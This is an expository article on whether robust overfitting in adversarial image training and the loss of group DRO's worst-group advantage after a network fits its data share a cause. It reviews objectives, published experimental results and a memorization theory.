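# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and the collapse of group-robust training: are they the same failure?

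## What are the two failures, and how could they be related?

Robust overfitting and group-robust collapse are both failures of neural networks trained to perform well in the worst case rather than on average. Robust overfitting occurs in adversarial training, which trains a network on slightly distorted inputs so that small distortions will not fool it. Past a certain point in training, the network keeps getting better at resisting distortions of its training images but gets worse at resisting distortions of new ones. Group-robust collapse occurs in group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which aims to raise a network's accuracy on whichever group in the data it handles worst. On new data from that group, group DRO loses much or all of its advantage over ordinary training once the network fits all its training data.

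Both failures look like overfitting. Large networks trained in the ordinary way can usually fit every training example and still do well on new ones, but training for the worst case seems to bring overfitting back. The two failures could have one cause or two, and the answer depends partly on what "the same failure" means.

### Three objectives and one set of birds

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ training images, $y_i$ for its label, $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ for its output. The loss $\ell$ is a number that is small when the network gives the right label a high probability and large when it is confidently wrong. ERM minimizes the average loss:

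$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

An average can hide errors on a small group, as in Waterbirds, an image task where a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land, so the network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Label and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images and therefore a little over 1% of the weight in the ERM average.

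Suppose one network has a loss of 3 on the waterbirds on land and 0.1 on everything else, and a second network has a loss of 0.2 everywhere. The first averages about 0.13, so by the ERM objective it is the better network, although it is hopeless on one of the four groups. Group DRO reverses the ranking. It takes the average loss within each group $g$, of size $n_g$, and minimizes the largest of these averages:

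$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The first network now scores 3 and the second 0.2. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, but not for the images the network classifies later. Researchers usually measure performance by worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any group.

Adversarial training addresses a different danger. An attacker can often make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore put the attacker inside the objective. In the finite-sample version, with $\Delta$ standing for the set of permitted perturbations, it reads:

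$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes an attacker may make to an image. A common choice lets each colour value of a pixel, stored on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. For Waterbirds, the objective is the average loss over the 4,795 pictures after each has been given the allowed change that raises its loss most. Waterbirds on land still have about 1% of the weight, because the average counts every picture equally.

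The important difference between these formulas is the position of the maximum. Adversarial training takes it inside the average, so each image has its own worst case, while group DRO takes it outside, so there is one worst case for the whole dataset.

The maximum in adversarial training is also harder to compute. Group DRO compares four averages, while adversarial training has to search a space with as many dimensions as the image has colour values, so it approximates the maximum, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes how PGD starts from a random perturbation, shifts every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the budget, and repeats these two steps, typically ten times. The training algorithm then updates the parameters on the perturbed images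 as if they were ordinary ones. Because the maximum is approximate, robust accuracy, the share of examples that the network still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### Fitting the training data, and the gap that remains

A low loss on training images is useful only if the classifier also does well on new images. In the standard terms, given in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), the empirical error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two. Classical theory bounds this gap when the class of available classifiers is simple enough, but for modern networks the class is so large that the bounds become vacuous.

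Such networks can interpolate, which means fitting every training example with zero or nearly zero error. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use "overparameterization" to mean increasing a model's size beyond the point where it reaches zero training error. Beyond that point, many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and the essential question, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), becomes which of these solutions the optimizer finds. A training algorithm's tendency towards some solutions over others is called its implicit bias.

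On Waterbirds, one interpolating network might classify by the shape of the bird and memorize a few odd photographs, meaning that it fits them through details that do not help with other examples. Another might classify by background and memorize the images where the background misleads, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Both networks have zero training error and may have similar average accuracy on new images, but the first would be much more accurate on new waterbirds on land.

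Interpolation is a stricter condition in adversarial training because the network has to correctly label every permitted perturbation of every training image, not just the image itself.

For both methods one can split the worst-case risk on new data into two terms:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) \;=\; \hat{R}_{\text{worst}}(\theta) \;+\; \delta_{\text{worst}}(\theta)$$

The left side is the worst-case test risk, which is the expected loss under attack for adversarial training and the highest expected loss of any group for group DRO. The first term on the right is the same quantity computed on the training set, and the second is the worst-case generalization gap. Sagawa and colleagues define the gap this way for groups, and the same definition applies to attacks. The equation holds by definition, so it doesn't explain either failure by itself. But both methods minimize only the training term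 and leave the gap out of their objectives.

In robust overfitting, the training term falls while the left-hand side rises, so the gap must be growing faster than the training term shrinks. Rice and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where robust test error rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% by the end of training.

Each group has its own gap $\delta_g$, so the worst group in training may not be the worst in testing. The worst-case test risk is the largest value of $\hat{R}_g + \delta_g$ over the groups. When the network fits all the training data, each $\hat{R}_g$ is close to zero, so the worst-case test risk is close to the largest $\delta_g$, and reducing the worst training loss further barely changes it. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found the same worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% for ERM and group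 DRO after training to convergence, though group DRO kept some of its advantage on Waterbirds.

These definitions do not quite match. We identify robust overfitting by comparing a network with an earlier version of itself, and group-robust collapse by comparing two methods after both have fitted the data. A network could therefore show group-robust collapse without ever having performed better on the worst group.

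A large gap between training and test robust error is also not enough to count as robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) defines poor robust generalization as low robust error in training and high error in testing, and robust overfitting as a test result that gets worse with continued training. Some papers use "robust overfitting" more loosely. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a larger generalization gap for robust loss than for ordinary loss. A network could have that gap from early in training without its test result ever getting worse.

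Robust overfitting is also distinct from catastrophic overfitting, a failure of adversarial training with a single-step attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists that attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones, even on the training images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data.

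### Moving inputs and changing weights

Both objectives are min-max problems: an inner step makes the loss as large as it can, and an outer step adjusts the parameters to make that maximum small. They are also both cases of distributionally robust optimization, whose general form Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace back to work on inventory problems in the 1950s. In the notation used here it is

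$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$, the ambiguity set, contains all the data distributions that the network should be prepared for.

This common form is weak evidence of a common failure, because many other problems share it. The survey *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) lists robust training and fair inference as min-max problems alongside image generators and radio communication under jamming. The two methods differ in what $\mathcal{Q}$ contains, which matters more than the form they share.

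For group DRO, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of the groups. Writing $\hat{L}_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss in group $g$, and $q_g$ for non-negative weights that sum to 1, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g \, \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

The sum is linear in the weights, so its maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, which gives back the earlier formula. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts the weight gradually. It raises the weight of groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and then takes a gradient step on the parameters in which each example counts in proportion to its group's weight. If all the weight goes to the 56 images of waterbirds on land, each counts for 1/56 of the objective instead of 1/4,795, about 86 times as much as under ERM, but the group gains no new images.

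For adversarial training, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions produced by moving training images within the budget. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, express this as a transport problem with an infinite cost for moving an image too far or changing its label. Each image keeps its weight of 1/4,795, but the network trains on altered images that are not in the dataset.

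Neither operation can do what the other does. Reweighting cannot create new inputs. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that ambiguity sets built from information divergences, which compare distributions through ratios of probabilities, cannot account for a change in which inputs are possible, and that adversarial robustness requires such a change. Small movements cannot shift weight between widely separated clusters of data. The operations can still be used together. Birrell and Ebrahimi moved training images and also gave more weight to the vulnerable ones, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points.

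The difference is clearest at interpolation. Suppose a network has zero loss on each of the 4,795 images, a limit that real losses only approach. Every weighted average of these losses is also zero, so the inner maximization of group DRO cannot raise the loss by changing the group weights. The inner maximization of adversarial training may still raise it by perturbing the pixels, because zero loss on one image does not guarantee low loss on nearby images. It cannot raise the loss only when the network fits every permitted perturbation of every training image.

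### Same curve, same cause or same cures

The weakest claim is that both failures follow the same curve, in which worst-case test performance peaks and then declines while worst-case training performance keeps improving. Supporting this claim would require recording both measures after every pass through the data, for both methods. Final accuracies are not enough, because a network that never did well on its worst group can end with the same accuracy as one that did well and then declined. Learning rates would also have to be comparable. Rice and colleagues saw the decline begin shortly after the first learning rate cut on CIFAR-10, and with a single-step attack, a different schedule and only 50 passes, they could end a run near its best point and avoid the decline. Even a perfect match would be only weak evidence that the failures are the same, because many kinds of overfitting produce this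 curve.

A much stronger claim is that the failures share a cause, meaning that one mechanism produces both. The best evidence would be an experiment in which removing only that mechanism makes both failures disappear. A theorem that derives both from one set of assumptions would also count, to the extent that real networks meet those assumptions. An experiment on synthetic data by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues is a model for the group side. They replaced the misleading feature (the counterpart of the background) with uninformative noise, and larger models stopped doing worse on the worst group. They trained with fixed group weights, not group DRO, but the logic of the experiment is right.

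It is less clear what to remove in adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that empirical studies point to sharp loss landscapes, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss steeply, and to the memorization of non-robust examples. Memorization also occurs in group-robust training, which suggests a link, but the word may describe two different processes, since fitting 56 rare photographs is not obviously the same as fitting worst-case perturbations of common ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) focuses on the adversarial objective and reports that a reformulation in which attacker and network no longer optimize the same loss eliminates robust overfitting. If the fault lies in how training chooses perturbations, group DRO cannot share it, because it has no perturbations.

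The two failures might also have the same cures, whether or not they share a cause. To test this, one could apply the same remedy at several strengths in both settings and record the training risk and the gap separately, since a remedy can shrink the gap and still fail by raising the training risk too much. Kulynych and colleagues tried adding random noise to the gradients on both problems. This gave competitive results on several group tasks and reduced the overfitting of adversarial loss. But they chose the noise because of a theory in which sufficiently stable training keeps every bounded property of a model, including group loss and adversarial loss, similar on training and test data. A remedy that general could work on two unrelated failures. A remedy that clearly works in one setting and fails in the other, at comparable strengths, would be more informative, because it would count against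 a shared cause.

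## How does robust accuracy fall late in adversarial training?

Researchers first found that adversarially trained networks do badly on new images, and later that further training makes them worse. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a network that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Rice and colleagues tracked robust test error throughout training and found that it was lower earlier in training than at the end.

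They used four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On each, they trained against PGD attacks under two kinds of budget, using ten attack steps on the smaller datasets. The $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each colour value, to 8 out of 255 on the three smaller datasets and 4 out of 255 on ImageNet. The $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this budget was 128/255, or about 0.5, on the smaller datasets.

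On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate, which scales each update to the parameters, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. The table gives robust test error in per cent, where "best" is the lowest value at any checkpoint and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$, best | $\ell_\infty$, final | $\ell_2$, best | $\ell_2$, final |
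|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

Robust error rose in all eight cases. When Rice and colleagues replaced PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack, error still rose late in training, from 53.7% to 59.8%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances robust against ordinary accuracy, it rose from 45.0% to 50.6%.

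The rises on ImageNet are the largest and the least reliable. Rice and colleagues started from models that another group had released and trained them further. Error then fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs of the $\ell_\infty$ run. The paper also gives three values for the $\ell_2$ budget on ImageNet (76/255, 128/255 and 3). The most plausible is 3, because the attack moved in steps of 0.5.

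The best robust error is the minimum of many noisy measurements and the final error is an average, so a gap between them would appear even if the error only fluctuated. In one run with additional unlabelled images, the gap was 6.9 points, and Rice and colleagues attribute most of it to fluctuation. Noise cannot explain the 8.2-point gap in their main CIFAR-10 result, because the error differs by only a few tenths of a point across the last five epochs. Picking the best checkpoint by its test error could also make that error look too low, but when they used 1,000 held-out training images to pick a checkpoint for a smaller network, its robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

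### The learning rate and the shape of the curve

On CIFAR-10, training looks normal for the first 100 epochs. When the learning rate first drops, robust test error falls suddenly and reaches its minimum within a few epochs. It then climbs, with most of the increase coming soon after the drop. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found similar timing in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, where robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of a 200-epoch run.

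Accuracy on unperturbed images hardly suffers. In the main CIFAR-10 run, test error on these images even fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* examines which test images account for the fall in robust accuracy. Between the best and last checkpoints, a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network of moderate size) stopped correctly classifying 10.2% of the test images under attack and began correctly classifying another 3.3%. The final network still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly when they were unperturbed, but its accuracy on them dropped as the perturbation grew, so a smaller change is now enough to fool it.

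The decline follows a sudden cut in the learning rate, but lowering the rate gradually did not prevent it. Rice and colleagues tried lowering it in small steps over 500 epochs, linearly, and along a cosine curve. The test error curves became smoother but still turned upwards, and in each case the best checkpoint was worse than with the sudden cut. A cyclic schedule, in which the rate climbs to 0.2 and then returns to zero, put the best checkpoint near the end of training, but stretching that schedule from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the final result worse.

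Keeping the learning rate high prevents the fall. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 without cutting the rate, and robust accuracy had not declined by the end. When they cut the rate, the decline began right after the cut, whichever epoch they chose, and a larger cut made it worse. But without a cut, robust accuracy also levelled off on the training images. A network that avoids robust overfitting this way never comes close to fitting its data, and it misses the brief improvement that follows a cut.

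Robust overfitting probably depends on a low learning rate, which most schedules reach by a cut. This fits the SVHN runs as well as the other results. On SVHN, robust test error began to rise before any cut, after only nine epochs in the $\ell_2$ run. Rice and colleagues started these runs at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 networks reach only after their first cut. They suspect that the SVHN runs were already below the rate at which robust overfitting sets in.

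### More width and more training are not interchangeable

In ordinary training, test error often follows a pattern called double descent as networks get larger. It falls, rises around the size at which the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Longer training also lets a network fit more complicated functions, so one might expect it to eventually reduce test error, as increasing the network's size does.

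Rice and colleagues tested this with Wide ResNets, convolutional networks whose layers can be widened by a chosen factor. They trained networks of many widths to convergence and recorded the best and the final robust test error of each. Final error showed double descent, getting worse and then better again as width increased. It peaked well before the networks were wide enough to fit all the training images under attack, whereas in ordinary training the peak comes at about that point. Yet at every width, the network was clearly less robust at the end of training than at its best.

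The main CIFAR-10 result came from a network with a width factor of 10. With a width factor of 20, the largest that could be run, the best robust error was 41.8% and the final robust error was 48.8%. Doubling the width lowered the final error by 2.6 points, while keeping the narrower network's best checkpoint would have lowered it by 8.2. Greater width improves both the best and final errors, but robust accuracy still falls late in training.

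A first difference from the group setting is the effect of model size. In adversarial training, larger networks do better on the worst-case measure beyond the hump, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group when the data contained a misleading feature.

### The fall starts before the network fits its data

Group-robust collapse requires a complete fit to the training data. Whether robust overfitting does too depends on how many training images the network still gets wrong under attack when its robust accuracy on the test set peaks.

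*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports results for ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds. Each was taken at its peak robust test accuracy and attacked on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. All ten misclassified the same 8,360 images and correctly classified another 25,927, so each network's robust training error at its peak must have been between 17% and 48%. For a larger Wide ResNet (depth 34, width factor 10), the bounds are 5% and 57%. The larger network may have been closer to fitting the training set fully, but neither architecture had done so at its peak.

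By the end of training, little of this error remains. The same paper describes a test on the 5,217 images that ResNet-18s had misclassified at their peak in all sixty runs, which covered six training methods. The labels of these images were shuffled, so a network could fit them only by memorizing. Adversarial training still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them. The robust test curve was indistinguishable from the one with correct labels, which suggests that the network learns little of general use from these images even when their labels are right. Rice and colleagues found that robust training error was higher at the best checkpoint than at the end for every network width they tried.

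Test robustness starts to fall while a ResNet-18 still misclassifies at least a sixth of its training images under attack, and it keeps falling as the network fits the rest. Complete interpolation under attack therefore cannot trigger robust overfitting, but fitting the last, hardest part of the training data still could. That would allow a link to group-robust training, where the last images fitted may well come from the rare group. Error on the unperturbed training images is lower at the same checkpoint, because any image the network gets wrong without a perturbation also counts as wrong under attack.

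Two studies give little reason to expect robustness to return if adversarial training went on for much longer, though neither concerns adversarial training directly. Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained in the ordinary way can become robust long after they have fitted their data. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) reproduces the effect for small networks on handwritten digits, but traces it to an optimizer whose effective learning rate had become too high, and concludes that ResNets do not really become robust this way.

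### The effect depends on the budget

Wei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255. The late fall in robust accuracy was relatively mild at 2 and more severe at the larger budgets. Wang and colleagues tested budgets from 0, which is ordinary training, to 20, and found that the fall grew up to a budget of about 10 and then shrank. They also used more attack steps at larger budgets, so the position of the peak may depend partly on how thoroughly the attack searched.

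The budget may also explain why the $\ell_2$ rises in Rice and colleagues' results are smaller than the $\ell_\infty$ rises on the three small datasets. A perturbation that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget on all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times their $\ell_2$ budget. But the budget can't fully explain the difference, since the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ rises on CIFAR-100 are nearly equal (6.7 and 5.7 points).

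An experiment comparing adversarial training with group DRO could miss robust overfitting altogether if its perturbation budget is small. Finding no fall in robust accuracy at 2/255 would be little evidence of what happens at 8/255.

### Where robust overfitting still appears

Robust accuracy can still fall late in training with newer architectures and optimizers. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for adversarial training, with Muon, a newer optimizer that rebalances each matrix of updates so that no direction dominates. Their networks included vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, at the best and last checkpoints of 100 epochs. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained against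 $\ell_\infty$ attacks only, and the ImageNet network against two kinds of attack mixed together.

| Network and dataset | SGD, best | SGD, last | Muon, best | Muon, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | 41.7 | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 44.1 | 37.2 | 46.7 | 43.8 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 30.4 | 19.9 |
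| ViT-L, CIFAR-10 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 31.8 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.2 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 9.3 |

With SGD, every network lost robust accuracy. The ImageNet result is especially useful because earlier evidence on ImageNet was so noisy. Yan and colleagues tested on only 2,000 images, but the drop from 22.2% to 8.4% is far too large to be sampling error. The largest model, ViT-L, has 303 million parameters, which is small compared with current language models, so the table does not show what happens at much greater scale.

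Robust accuracy barely falls in some of the Muon runs and in several runs with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that seeks parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. With that optimizer, the robust accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$-trained Wide ResNet-34-10 went from 46.1% to 46.2%. In adversarial distillation, a network learns from the predictions of an already robust teacher, and the size of the fall can vary with the teacher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports an average fall of 7.2 points over five distillation methods with one teacher and 0.5 points with another. Robust overfitting is thus still the normal outcome of the standard recipe, but it can be avoided when training on perturbed images.

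There is much less evidence from models that handle language. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports "robust generalization overfitting" during adversarial prompt tuning of vision-language models, which match images with text. The paper uses the term for a gap in robust loss between the classes used in tuning and new classes. The gap appeared at every learning rate and training length tested, from 50 to 200 epochs, but it doesn't show that robust accuracy falls as training continues.

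There seems to be no published evidence on whether language models undergo robust overfitting, a decline in robustness to the attack used in training. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a different weakness of adversarial training, in which a model that has learned to withstand one kind of perturbation, such as swapped synonyms, may remain vulnerable to paraphrases. A test for robust overfitting would have to track robustness to the training attack on held-out text, over enough epochs for the model to fit its training examples.

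## What happens to worst-group accuracy once a network fits its data?

The main evidence for group-robust collapse comes from three classification tasks on which Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO. Waterbirds is the smallest. In CelebA, the network must tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs, and gender is the misleading attribute because only 1,387 of them show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the network must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a word such as "never" or "nobody", so the smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 pairs, is the one in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

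The image model was ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and the text model was BERT, a language model from 2018. Both were pretrained, meaning they started from parameters learned on large general datasets. Training lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI, with only the usual mild regularization (measures that discourage a close fit to the training data). By the end, every model correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

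| Dataset | Smallest group | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Sagawa and colleagues report "no improvements" in worst-group test accuracy from group DRO. That is right for CelebA and nearly right for MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO is 16.9 points ahead. The limited number of test images cannot explain this lead, since they estimate that it causes a standard deviation of about two points for a similar model. Accuracy may vary more than that between repeated training runs.

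### Group DRO falls while ERM rises

On CelebA, group DRO did well on the worst group early in training. In a much shorter run with the same settings, its worst-group test accuracy was 88.3% after one epoch, compared with 41.1% after 50 epochs. A learning-rate cut set off the fall in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, but here the learning rate was constant. Worst-group training accuracy was only 85.1% after the first epoch, so at least part of the fall may have come before the network fitted its data, as in robust overfitting. Two measurements cannot show when the fall began, however.

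ERM's worst-group accuracy instead rose, from 25.0% to 41.1% on CelebA and from 6.7% to 60.0% on Waterbirds, where group DRO fell from 86.0% to 76.9%. Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds therefore shrank by 62 points, 53 of which came from ERM's improvement. On CelebA, about three quarters of the lost lead came from group DRO getting worse, and on MultiNLI nearly all of it did. Group-robust collapse therefore combines a decline in group DRO with an improvement in ERM, and only the decline resembles robust overfitting.

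Later replications also found a decline. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, used the same three datasets and CivilComments, where the network must recognize toxic online comments despite misleading mentions of demographic groups. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then fell. The same happened with reweighting, which gives each group a fixed weight so that all groups count equally. On Waterbirds, where training ran for 360 epochs, the best group DRO models came from epoch 6 on average and the best ERM models from epoch 257.

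*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared group DRO's last checkpoint with the one that did best on held-out data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM, last | Group DRO, best | Group DRO, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 90.7 | 68.5 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 90.6 | 66.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 73.5 | 70.1 |
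| CivilComments | 61.0 | 80.4 | 70.6 |

Group DRO got worse on all four datasets, but it lost its whole advantage only on Waterbirds and kept a 22-point advantage on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had found the reverse for these two datasets. Results for the last checkpoint varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6.0 points on Waterbirds and 7.8 on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned group DRO for its best checkpoint and included strong weight decay in the search, so the last checkpoint may not always have fitted its training data. Whether an advantage survives probably depends more on these training details than on the dataset.

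The results of Idrissi and colleagues support the same conclusion. With only weak weight decay and no early stopping, group DRO lost an average of 10.3 points of worst-group accuracy across the four datasets, while ERM lost 9.4. Group DRO's lead therefore shrank only slightly, from 7.0 points to 6.1. Some of these models may not have fitted their data either, since training on the two text datasets lasted only seven epochs. Still, the evidence that group DRO gets worse late in training is stronger than the evidence that it loses its entire advantage.

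### The effect of the weights fades slowly

Group DRO differs from ERM only in the weights it gives to the groups, so it would lose its advantage if those weights stopped affecting the result. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with fixed class weights. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and multiplied the loss on one class by a factor as small as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

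The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models with the same weighting but different random starting points. So changing the weighting by a large factor seems to have mattered no more than changing the random seed. The comparison is slightly unfair, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

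The importance weights still had some effect after the network fitted its data. Byrd and Lipton report that the share of images assigned to each class began to converge long after training accuracy was perfect. When they trained BERT to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually train BERT on a new task for three or four. This lingering effect may be why group DRO kept part of its lead on Waterbirds.

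Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, may also preserve some of the effect. In Byrd and Lipton's ResNets, the importance weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs with batch normalization, but not without it. The ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds also uses batch normalization, but this cannot fully explain the Waterbirds result, because group DRO kept no advantage on CelebA with the same architecture.

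Removing examples had a lasting effect, but weighting them did not. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of one class's images, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and giving the remaining images more weight did not correct this. Proofs for linear models also imply that the weights should eventually stop mattering. But Byrd and Lipton's data had no misleading attribute. The weights' fading effect can explain why group DRO ends up like ERM, but not why both do so badly on the rare group.

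### Memorizing the minority

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution has to memorize the fewest examples. They illustrate this with 3,000 simulated examples, each with a label $y$ and a misleading attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. The attribute equals the label in 90% of the examples, which form the majority. Each example has 100 core features, which depend on the label, and 100 spurious features, which depend on the attribute:

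$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, 100\,I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, I)$$

Each core feature is the label plus noise with a variance of 100, and each spurious feature is the attribute plus noise with a variance of 1. Averaging the 100 core features reduces the noise variance to 1, so a classifier that uses only this average gets about 16% of the examples wrong and would have to memorize about 480 of them to reach zero training error. Averaging the spurious features reveals the attribute almost perfectly, so a classifier that uses this average is right on the 2,700 majority examples and has to memorize only the 300 minority examples. The second classifier memorizes fewer examples, but it will fail on new minority examples.

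The simulation results are consistent with this arithmetic. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the data, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did better on the worst group than small ones when the majority and minority were equally large. In that case, a classifier based on the attribute would have had to memorize 1,500 examples. Increasing model size also did less harm when the spurious features were noisier.

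Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Each example now has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one training example's noise vector to the parameter vector $w$ can therefore correct the classifier's output on that example while hardly changing its output on any other. Each example memorized this way makes $w$ longer.

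The proof compares two kinds of classifier that fit all $n$ training examples, of which $n_{\min}$ belong to the minority. With $\sigma^2$ for the overall size of the noise and $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ for positive constants, there is a classifier that ignores the core feature and satisfies

$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}} \rVert^2 \;\le\; \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}$$

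whereas every classifier that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

$$\lVert w_{\text{core}} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

The first bound grows with the size of the minority and the second with the size of the whole dataset. Training approaches the direction of the shortest $w$ among linear classifiers that fit the data, so the trained classifier relies on the spurious feature when the minority is small enough. The resulting theorem shows that worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features. Without noise features, a classifier cannot memorize the data, and a reweighted one can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

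The theorem assumes that at least 99.95% of the examples belong to the majority, compared with 95% in Waterbirds. It proves that the mechanism can occur, but not that it occurs in Waterbirds or CelebA.

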